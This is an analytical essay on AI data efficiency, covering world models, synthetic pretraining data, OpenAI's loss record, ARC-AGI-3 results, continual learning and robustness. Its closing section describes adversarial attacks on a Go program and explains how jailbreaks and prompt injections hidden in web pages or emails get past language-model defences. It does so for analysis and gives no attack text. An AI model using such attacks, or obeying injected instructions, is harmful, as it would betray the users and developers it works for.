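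Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long test games and made an iron pickaxe, a necessary step on the way, in 29%. An earlier OpenAI agent that imitated 270,000 hours of YouTube video, about 100 times as much data, seldom got beyond making sticks. Dreamer 4 is still a very poor player, since experienced humans need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier Dreamer found diamonds by playing the game itself, within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at the game's 20 steps a second. Dreamer 4's advance was to do all its trial and error inside its learned model of the game, which matters for a robot that could break something while it learns.

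Another result from Dreamer 4 may prove more useful. When the researchers removed the record of mouse and keyboard actions from all but 100 hours of the video, the world model still predicted the effects of actions nearly as well. Video without such records is plentiful, so a machine could in principle learn how the world works mostly by watching, as LeCun says babies do. It might then need only a little practice to connect what it sees to its own movements.

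Training Dreamer 4 took between 256 and 1,024 of Google's AI chips, even though the model has only 2 billion parameters. Its world model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds and sometimes changes the items in a player's inventory for no reason.

Language models mostly train without a separate simulator of this kind. They hardly need one for programming, because running a program takes little time or money and gives the true result. A learned simulator would help most where trials are slow or expensive, such as laboratory work or running a business, but nobody has built one broad enough for that. The lack of a learned simulator can't explain the gap between machines and people in learning to drive, because Waymo and Tesla already train their cars in such simulators.

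### Getting more out of the same text

Developers have had little reason to economize on text, because adding new pages was easier than getting more out of old ones. This is changing, because the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year while the text on the web grows by only 3%, according to estimates that Kim and colleagues cite. They asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute.

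They used 200 million tokens, about as much language as an eighteen-year-old has heard or read. With ordinary training, models that had too many parameters or made too many passes over the text memorised it and got worse at predicting new text, so a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so discourages memorising, fixed this. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, bigger models did better again.

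The researchers then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which helped more than making one model larger. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. They estimate that infinitely many infinitely large models would match it with 5.17 times as much. However, each of the five models is 140 times the size that Chinchilla's rule recommends for so little text. If each made 16 passes over the text, as the paper's tuning rule implies, training all five would take about 11,000 times the compute of one pass by a model of the recommended size. The increase over the standard method they compared against is smaller, because that method also used an oversized model and repeated the text. Some of the extra compute is temporary, because a single small model can learn from the group's output and keep 83% of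 the benefit.

A further experiment more closely resembles an educated adult learning one more thing. The group trained an already pretrained language model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight such models together averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The paper reports this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. But about half the improvement came from smaller batches and repeated passes over the data, which the larger run did not use, so the comparison overstates the method's benefit. Even so, it suggests that a good part of the gap in learning new skills comes from careless use of data.

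Another way to need less human-written text is to have a model write more text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find pairs of related documents in the training text, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it, and train a model to write the second document of each pair from the first. Then they run this model over the whole collection to produce new documents, and train on the real and synthetic text together. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it largely misses what two documents about the same idea have in common.

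A 3-billion-parameter model that read 10 billion tokens of real text 20 times answered 47.7% of test questions correctly. Adding synthetic documents raised this to 50.0%, while using 20 times as much real text raised it to 53.2%. The synthetic documents therefore provided 42% of the gain that the extra real text did. Because test scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data, this is roughly equivalent to having 3 or 4 times as much real text. In a larger experiment the figure was 48%, but the researchers ran out of unique documents, so the comparison model had only about 10 times as much text. In each experiment the models trained on the same number of tokens, which took 59,000 chip-hours per model in the larger one. That figure excludes the computation needed to find the pairs and write the documents.

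Three papers from 2026 show how far such methods might go:

- Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a model rewrite each document 32 times, which saved 1.48 times the text. Inserting generated explanations between the parts of each document, to make one very long document, raised the saving to 1.80. But the writer was an outside model, Llama 3.1, which had itself read about 15 trillion tokens, or 75,000 times as much as the model it was helping.
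- Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, removed this advantage. Their rewriter was the same size as the model in training and had learned from the same 5 billion tokens. Adding its rewrites still beat the best result from real text alone at every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. They also counted the cost. Reading and rewriting a document takes about two thirds as much compute as training on the result.
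- Qin and colleagues found a ceiling. However often a model rereads or paraphrases a fixed text, the benefit levels off, and it levels off sooner for larger models. By their formula, endless rereading is worth about twice as much fresh text again for a model with 3 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. For one with 5 trillion parameters it is worth only a tenth more.

The last figure extrapolates more than 8,000-fold from the largest model they trained, so it is only a hint. It fits the other results, which all come from models with very little text for their size. By Roberts and colleagues' accounting, writing the documents for synthetic bootstrapped pretraining adds roughly 8% to the compute used in the larger experiment and 25% in the smaller one. So saving data can take fairly little extra compute at first, but saving the last factor of two takes a great deal.

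One method needs no extra text. The LessWrong essay describes work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who first trained a language model on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The model had to work out each rule from the pattern. After only 160 million tokens of this training, it learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. It also did better than a model first trained on ten times as much web text. The training gave the model a useful prior without teaching it anything about the world. The gain is modest, but evolution could have fitted this kind of head start into a small genome.

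### Innate rewards

Evolution could also have supplied goals. In an interview with Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued that people inherit mainly reward functions, the signals that guide what the brain learns. Hunger and pain are obvious examples, but curiosity is probably more important for data efficiency, because a baby that gets bored with what it can already predict will spend its time on what it can't.

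Curiosity helps machines learn. Agent57, a DeepMind program that rewards itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari set, including those where rewards are rarest. It had no two-hour limit on play, so the result shows that curiosity can get a program unstuck but gives little evidence of how quickly. A simple curiosity reward also isn't enough to make a program learn as fast as people, because the program that learned so much more slowly than people in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues had one.

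Innate rewards may be richer than anything engineers have tried, but this is hard to test because nobody has a list of them. The essay accepts that they matter but warns that copying them may be difficult, because evolution tuned them over hundreds of millions of years and each trial took a whole lifetime. Byrnes, who has written a lot about designing reward functions, seems to doubt that innate rewards explain much of the difference in data efficiency.

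### Whether a major algorithm is missing

Byrnes thinks machines need more data mainly because they lack a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. He expects it to be a form of reinforcement learning with a world model, and so much better than present methods that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch. The essay argues instead that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that known techniques can close most of the rest: larger models, world models, synthetic data, better rewards and continual learning. These techniques mostly save data by using more compute, so the essay estimates that they would need at least 1,000 times the compute that the best consumer graphics card could supply.

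The two sides are closer than they appear. In the comments, the essay's author grants that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for training a world model that can keep learning and apply what it knows in new situations. Byrnes grants that comparing a teenager's practice with Waymo's whole fleet is unfair, and adds that data efficiency is not his main reason for expecting cheap AI. He relies more on estimates of how much computing the brain does. They disagree about whether the missing ideas will look familiar and whether they will make learning more efficient.

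Byrnes has a good objection to the evidence from world models. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from only 100 real games and simulated the rest, he would still want an explanation for the other 39,999,900, because people learning chess don't play millions of games in their heads. One commenter suggested that people might rehearse unconsciously and much faster than real time, which Byrnes finds implausible. If he is right, EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 don't learn the way people do, even when they need as little real experience. But developers can buy more compute, while real experience is often unavailable at any price, so the amount of real data is usually the better measure for predicting what machines will be able to do.

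He also points out that brains, unlike language models, learn all the time, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like a language model's layers. These differences don't show that the brain's approach would be better for a computer. The brain probably doesn't use backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each parameter should change, but the alternatives biologists have proposed don't beat it on ordinary hardware.

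The measurements don't fully support the essay's claim that known parts are enough. For text, the best method so far would cut the data needed by a factor of about 5 in the limit. That figure already includes the gain from making models infinitely large, so it can't be multiplied by the factor of 8 from the scaling law. If the remaining factor of thousands in reading isn't due to a missing algorithm, it must come from the extra things a language model learns, the senses, and priors, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. The claim is better supported for simple video games, where a world model has already brought a blank network up to a human's median score, and for adding a skill to a trained model, where better use of the data cut the amount needed by a factor of up to 17.5. On present evidence, known parts would shrink the gap a good deal, but learning that is both broad and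 quick still needs something more.

Driving would make a good test. Byrnes's strongest point is that no program yet learns to drive from general experience and a few dozen hours of practice. The essay's author replied by estimating a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, given about two years of varied driving and a few familiar additions, would learn to drive as well as a person. Two years of driving around the clock is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 900 times a teenager's 20 hours of practice but less than a fifth of the time a teenager has been awake.

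## How fast machines are getting better at learning new things

Premise 3 of the doubters' argument is that progress on the learning gap is slow. For data efficiency, the rate of progress depends on whether models learn during pretraining, on the spot from their input, or continually after release. During 2026, models got much better at learning on the spot. The amount of text needed in pretraining to reach a given level of skill has fallen far more slowly, and nobody has a good measure of progress in continual learning.

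### Better text and better recipes

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) tried to find out where the progress in pretraining had come from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe (the design of the network and the settings of the training program) and one public collection of text. They then trained models on mixed pairs, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations per model. They scored each model on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because loss would have been a misleading way to compare models that had read different collections.

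Training on the 2025 text instead of the 2019 text cut the compute a model needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0. Using the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of only 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, since adding them explains 88% of the variation in the scores. Multiplying the two savings gives an efficiency gain of about 44 times in six years, or a little less than a doubling every year.

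The 2019 collection was the kind of text used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The later collections are drawn from scrapes of the whole web and filtered much more cleverly, for instance with a program that predicts which pages will make a model better. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10<sup>19</sup> operations are enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. The 2019 collection had enough text for that, so the gain at this scale probably comes from better text rather than more of it. Some of the gain may come from filters that favour pages resembling the tests.

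These are savings in compute, and the savings in text are smaller. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and the most efficient way to shrink a training run is to cut both by about the same factor. A 44-fold saving in compute therefore means about 6.7 times less text, or a factor of 1.4 a year. Most of that comes from better training data. Over six years, improvements in the learning method, which are closer to what people mean by a better learner, cut compute by a factor of 3.7 and so roughly halved the text a small model needs.

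At a factor of 1.4 a year, closing a 50,000-fold gap in reading would take more than thirty years. That supports premise 3, but the forecast is weak because researchers spent those six years saving compute, while text was still plentiful. The work by Kim and colleagues suggests that a group trying to save text can improve efficiency several-fold in one project.

The experiment is also tiny. By Patel's figures, a frontier model takes up to 300 million times as much compute as the largest runs here. Patel and Han think the gains from better data might matter less at that size. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected data, while a large one can absorb almost anything useful without such careful selection. Strict filtering could even hurt a large model, because it would leave so little text that the model would have to train on it dozens of times. They also think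 that measuring progress by compute savings undervalues the work on training recipes, much of which went into making enormous runs possible. Runs on many thousands of chips can run out of memory, or their parameter updates can grow out of control or shrink to nothing. A 290-million-parameter model rarely has these problems.

### OpenAI's loss record

The best public evidence on frontier models comes from OpenAI's internal measurements. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by log-perplexity (another name for pretraining loss), and published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. For each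 model, *e* raised to minus the loss is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

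The differences look small, but a typical program has thousands of tokens, many of them easy to guess, so an improvement in the average comes mainly from the hard ones.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. So the typical probability used to grow by 2% a year and now grows by 17%. With only 13 data points, the ratio depends a lot on how one draws the lines. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

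The figure of 0.022 a year overstates progress during most of the slow period, because the loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out only a few months apart. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026.

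The shape of the curve may be misleading. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions to make, so unless OpenAI corrected for the change, it may have hidden some of the progress after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole bend is an artefact of measurement. He also objects that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code without making them better in general.

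The second objection looks weaker than the first. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) measured the losses of 19 models with published parameters on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. A model that did well on one usually did well on the others.

### A backlog or a faster pace

The forum user gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation for the bend in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, it finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months. That leaves time for OpenAI to fix its pretraining, apply two years of ordinary improvements and then use its idle computing capacity.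 On this account, OpenAI caught up with where it would otherwise have been, and the underlying pace of research need not have changed. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation unless there is a better one.

The figures fit it reasonably well. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 over the four years since GPT-3.5 averages about 0.06 a year, so the speed since February is nearly three times the long-run average instead of seven.

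*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, provides a partial test because it gives the company's own losses. It was published on December 4. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The two companies' loss levels can't be compared because they measure on different texts. Anthropic's loss should have fallen no faster than before if OpenAI's backlog explained everything, and much faster if the whole field had sped up sevenfold. The slight speedup suggests that most of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up and that some of it was real. The losses of models released in 2027 should settle the matter, because a backlog runs out.

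### Why a lower loss need not mean better data efficiency

A developer can lower the loss by making the model bigger, training it on more text, or getting more out of each token. Only the last is better data efficiency. The first two move the model along the scaling-law curve, while the last shifts the curve itself. To tell them apart, an outsider would need each model's parameter and token counts, but OpenAI's graph shows only dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the data as proof that pretraining still works but would like to see the same graph plotted against training compute. Even that wouldn't be enough, because the same compute can train a small model on a lot of text or a large model on little.

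The loss also doesn't reflect much of what happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss. They scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimated that among the 19 open models, released over 18 months, scores on this index rose by 6.9 points a year at the same loss, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress therefore happened without any fall in loss, though the share could be anywhere from a third to three quarters, and closed models may differ.

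In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to drop steeply, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index began to rise faster at that time, according to Techkoll. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long chain of output to think before answering, and that progress in this had been raising the indexes while the loss stood still. Whether or not they are right, the steeper drop in loss is poor evidence that machines now learn seven times as well.

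The BabyLM contest avoids the problem by limiting the training text to 100 million words, so any improvement there is an improvement in data efficiency. In the 2025 round the organisers also allowed only ten passes over the text, to keep entrants from winning just by using more compute, and added a track in which a small model learns from a larger model's feedback. The organisers report that some entries beat the best methods of earlier rounds, mostly through new training objectives and network designs. But feedback from a larger model trained on trillions of tokens indirectly brings in a lot of extra data, and the entries are small models that converse far less well than a thirteen-year-old. The contest shows steady improvement, without a bend like the one in OpenAI's curve.

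### Chollet's definition and the games that test it

Nobody judges a person's learning by how much they read as a child. A more natural test is to give them something unfamiliar and see how quickly they work it out. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet made this into a definition. Skill at a task, he argued, is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy any amount of skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form, a system that reaches the required skill at a task earns

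generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over many tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from what the system has already met. Priors are the relevant information it starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gets while practising. If two learners become equally good at chess, the one who knew less at the start and played fewer games is the more intelligent.

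Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to keep the priors equal. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles requires only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. This is close to what Lake and colleagues say infants have.

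ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. People can solve every game. The foundation ARC Prize runs the tests, and its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines artificial general intelligence as matching people both in the range of skills they can learn and in how efficiently they learn them.

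The score depends on how many actions the machine takes compared with people playing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine finishes it in *a*, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, with full marks for matching the baseline. A machine that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Low average scores are therefore ambiguous, since 1% could come from a machine that solves every level in ten times as many actions as the baseline or from one that matches the baseline on one level in a hundred and fails the rest.

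### From 0.51% to 99.9% in six months

The best score was 0.51% in March 2026, when leading models could already solve most of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. By July it was 7.78%. On September 3, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different harness, called a provider adapter. With the adapter, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

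In a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, a program needed hundreds of times as many key presses as people to finish a small unfamiliar game, even when the researchers hid the game's meaning. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, which also have little meaning to exploit, machines now need fewer actions than people. The two experiments used different games and very different machines, so they don't establish a trend, but the progress does not look slow.

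ARC Prize also reports that Astra turned what it saw into a compact set of logical rules about how the game works and made up a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. This amounts to a world model written in symbols. Astra wrote it in its input within a single game, while Dreamer 4 needed thousands of hours of video to learn a world model as a neural network.

The ability is not confined to the largest companies' newest models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built on an open model with 176 billion parameters, which the developers compressed until it could run on a single graphics processor without internet access. For each game it works roughly like this:

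1. The agent makes a guess about one of the rules.
2. It tries a short batch of actions that should show whether the guess is right.
3. It writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and any useful small programs into files.
4. When its input fills up, it starts afresh and reads the files again.

The model's parameters never change in response to the test games, and nobody trained a separate component to explore. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours.

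*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the results of the 2026 competitions, which ARC Prize announced on December 4. The winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition, where entries again had to run offline, with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed. Among commercial models, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

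### What the harness changes, and what a run costs

With either harness, the model receives a long series of requests, one for each move. The standard harness lets the model save notes for later requests. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of the conversation when it gets too long. The table shows Astra's scores at four levels of reasoning effort and the cost of a full run, to the nearest $100.

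| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper, because a model that reasons more before each move needs fewer moves and so fewer requests. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning barely affected the score, presumably because Astra didn't have to work everything out again each time.

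OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on simple puzzle games. The model's scores tripled when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six with OpenAI's.

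OpenAI's argument is sound, although the company obviously prefers the higher number. People solving a puzzle remember what they were thinking two moves ago, and taking that memory away from a machine tests something else. ARC Prize also has a fair reason for using its own harness, because it treats all companies' models alike. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also scores higher with an adapter, at 97.5% compared with 49.8% without one, according to Faisal. The adapter scores are the better guide to whether machines can learn a new game as quickly as people. The standard scores show how much worse models still do when they have to rely on notes.

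The speed of the jump from July to September needs a similar correction, because part of the jump came from the harness and the 7.78% and 99.9% scores come from different tests. Progress with the standard harness was still very fast. The best score rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in under two months and reached 81.2% by December.

### How much the ARC-AGI-3 scores prove

By Chollet's definition, a score of 100% doesn't establish how intelligent a model is. The test counts the actions a model takes in the game as its experience, but not the trillions of tokens it read beforehand or any practice on similar games that its developer arranged. Building the games from simple objects and basic geometry may keep prior knowledge roughly equal between people and untrained networks, but a large model could start with much more, including general tactics for exploring an unknown game.

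Small models with few priors do much worse. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card, using only about 1,000 puzzles. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that another network trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in the 2026 competition. These networks can only solve ARC puzzles, but they learn to do so from data that a person could look through in a few weeks. They may be more informative than Astra's perfect score for finding a more efficient way of learning.

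Gary Marcus made a different objection in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, that nobody yet knew how robust the new ability was. That was reasonable in September, and the large effect of the harness gives it some support. The games have fixed rules, simple graphics and no time limit, and nothing in them tries to deceive the player. A high score can't show that the same model would learn an unfamiliar office job, where the rules are vague and a wrong guess has consequences.

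The research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found none in one of them, an index based on WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted the results best. Models in this test must write working code for unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. If so, part of the progress elsewhere comes from models getting better at using many attempts and good tools, rather than learning more from each attempt.

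The history of the ARC tests has two possible explanations. Models may be getting better at learning unfamiliar things in general, or developers may be learning to train for each format once they have seen it. If the second is true, scores will start near zero again with every new version. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started at 0.51% even though models did well on its predecessor, which favours the second explanation, although going from still puzzles to games was a large step. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Existing models' scores on the first day will be more informative than scores six months later, because developers will not yet have had a chance to train for the format.

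None of this makes premise 3 true for learning on the spot. In March 2026, a sceptic could point to games that any adult can learn in a few minutes and that no machine could play, but nine months later that example no longer holds.

### Why learning in the input doesn't last

When GPT-6.2 Astra starts a new session after mastering a game, it retains nothing it learned about that game. As a model processes its input, each layer of the network computes and stores a set of numbers for every token, and the model uses these numbers to produce the next token. In-context learning takes place entirely in these stored numbers, which the software deletes when the session ends.

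Saving notes partly gets around this, and it is how most agents now keep going for days. Notes work well for facts that fit in a sentence, but the model has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need. Later it has to find the note and use part of its limited input to read it. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone and 98.6% with its reasoning preserved, even though these were single games that a person finishes in one sitting. A worker two years into a job has learned thousands of small things that were never written down.

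The alternative is to change the parameters, as pretraining does. Each parameter contributes to many abilities, so adjusting the parameters to fit only new material damages older knowledge, a problem known since the 1980s as catastrophic forgetting. Developers avoid this by mixing the new material with a lot of old material and training again. This is slow and expensive, so a model typically learns about new events when its developer releases the next version.

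Several groups have tried to make the changes smaller or better aimed. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta used a network with a large table of memory slots, where each token draws on only a few. To teach the model a new fact, they updated only the slots that the new text uses heavily and other text rarely uses. After ordinary training on a set of new facts, the model's score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small add-on, it fell by 71%. With the memory slots, it fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

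Another approach is to have the model write its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model read a passage, write notes on its implications, and train on them. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers. The model then answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But the model still forgot, doing worse on earlier passages as it studied new ones.

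*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a January 2026 paper by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, describes a training method that uses in-context learning. One copy of a model gets a worked example in its input, and another copy does not. The copy without the example writes an answer, and training shifts its token probabilities towards those of the copy with the example. The model gradually learns to do without examples what it could previously do only with them. Because it trains on its own answers, its parameters change less than they would if it imitated someone else's text. In the researchers' tests, one model learned several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones.

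These results are encouraging, but they come from small models that learned a few skills or a limited set of facts, while people keep learning for decades. The tests also differ from paper to paper, and none of the three papers compares the model with a person learning the same things. Measuring whether machines are closing the gap in continual learning would require a test like ARC-AGI-3 that lasts for months, with human newcomers as the baseline.

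Without such a test, any estimate of the pace is mostly guesswork. Progress could be fast, since work in 2025 and 2026 reduced a nearly total loss of old knowledge to a small one, at least in one experiment. It could also stay slow for reasons that have little to do with research. Notes and frequent new releases are good enough for many customers, and a model whose parameters keep changing after release is no longer the model its developer tested for safety.

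## Whether AI systems hold up in unfamiliar and hostile conditions

A machine that learns a new game in minutes may still fail when something changes. It can fail because the input is unlike its training data, because an opponent chose the input to make it fail, or because an occasional random slip ruins a long task. Progress on one of these problems does not necessarily bring progress on the others.

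AI systems can fail on unfamiliar inputs because training strengthens whatever works on the training data, including shortcuts. If nearly every training photograph of a cow also shows grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach.

An opponent can turn a rare mistake into a frequent one. Suppose a game-playing program misjudges one position in a billion. Ordinary players would almost never reach that position, but an opponent who has found it can steer every game towards it. A system's average performance is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform under attack.

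AI systems can also make random errors in familiar conditions where no one is trying to make them fail. If an agent, a model that carries out a task by taking actions on its own, gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will get through 69 steps only about half the time, because 0.99<sup>69</sup> is about 0.50.

### Superhuman Go programs and a weak opponent

The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and kept the tactics that worked. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat the attacker.

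The attacker lures the Go program KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late to save the stones. The attack worked even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and probably encountered such rings too rarely for training to correct the error.

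KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer added the new attacks to the training too, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, which searched 16 times as many positions per move. The later attacks used different shapes from the original, but a person could easily handle all of them.

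The fall from 97% to 56% is progress, but developers still hadn't removed the weakness after knowing about it for well over a year, even though the game has fixed rules and a board that both players can see. Patching individual attacks seems to make the next one harder to find without teaching the program the general principle that a surrounded group is in danger.

### Attacks on language models

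Language models face two main kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read while working for someone else. Injections work because the user's instructions and the outside material reach the model as one stream of tokens. Training teaches the model to treat them differently, but nothing in the network strictly separates them.

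The results since 2025 resemble those in Go. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against both kinds of attack. Most of the defences had stopped nearly every attack in their inventors' tests, but attackers who could adapt to the defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 also describes signs of improvement. The institute found jailbreaks for every system it tested, but some had become much harder to find. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for questions about biological weapons in one model, and over seven hours in a model released six months later. Part of this increase probably comes from separate filters that companies put around their models, so the models themselves may not be much harder to fool. That distinction makes little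 difference to someone worried about misuse, but it matters for premise 2, which is about how well machines cope.

### Small changes to familiar problems

A model can do well on a test because the problems, or very similar ones, were in its training data. The best-known attempt to check for this is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned school mathematics problems from a standard test into templates, so they could change the names and numbers while keeping the reasoning the same. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions.

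Adding an irrelevant detail lowered scores far more. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the text mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. The largest drop in score was 65 percentage points, while o1-preview, then OpenAI's best reasoning model, dropped 17.5. The researchers concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not really reason.

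Critics replied that many of the drops in scores from changing names and numbers were small enough to be due to chance, and that the new numbers were often larger, which makes the arithmetic harder. The drops from adding irrelevant details are better evidence, but a student might also assume that the small kiwis matter, because schoolbook problems rarely mention a fact for no reason. Without scores for people on the same altered problems, the study can't show how large the human advantage is.

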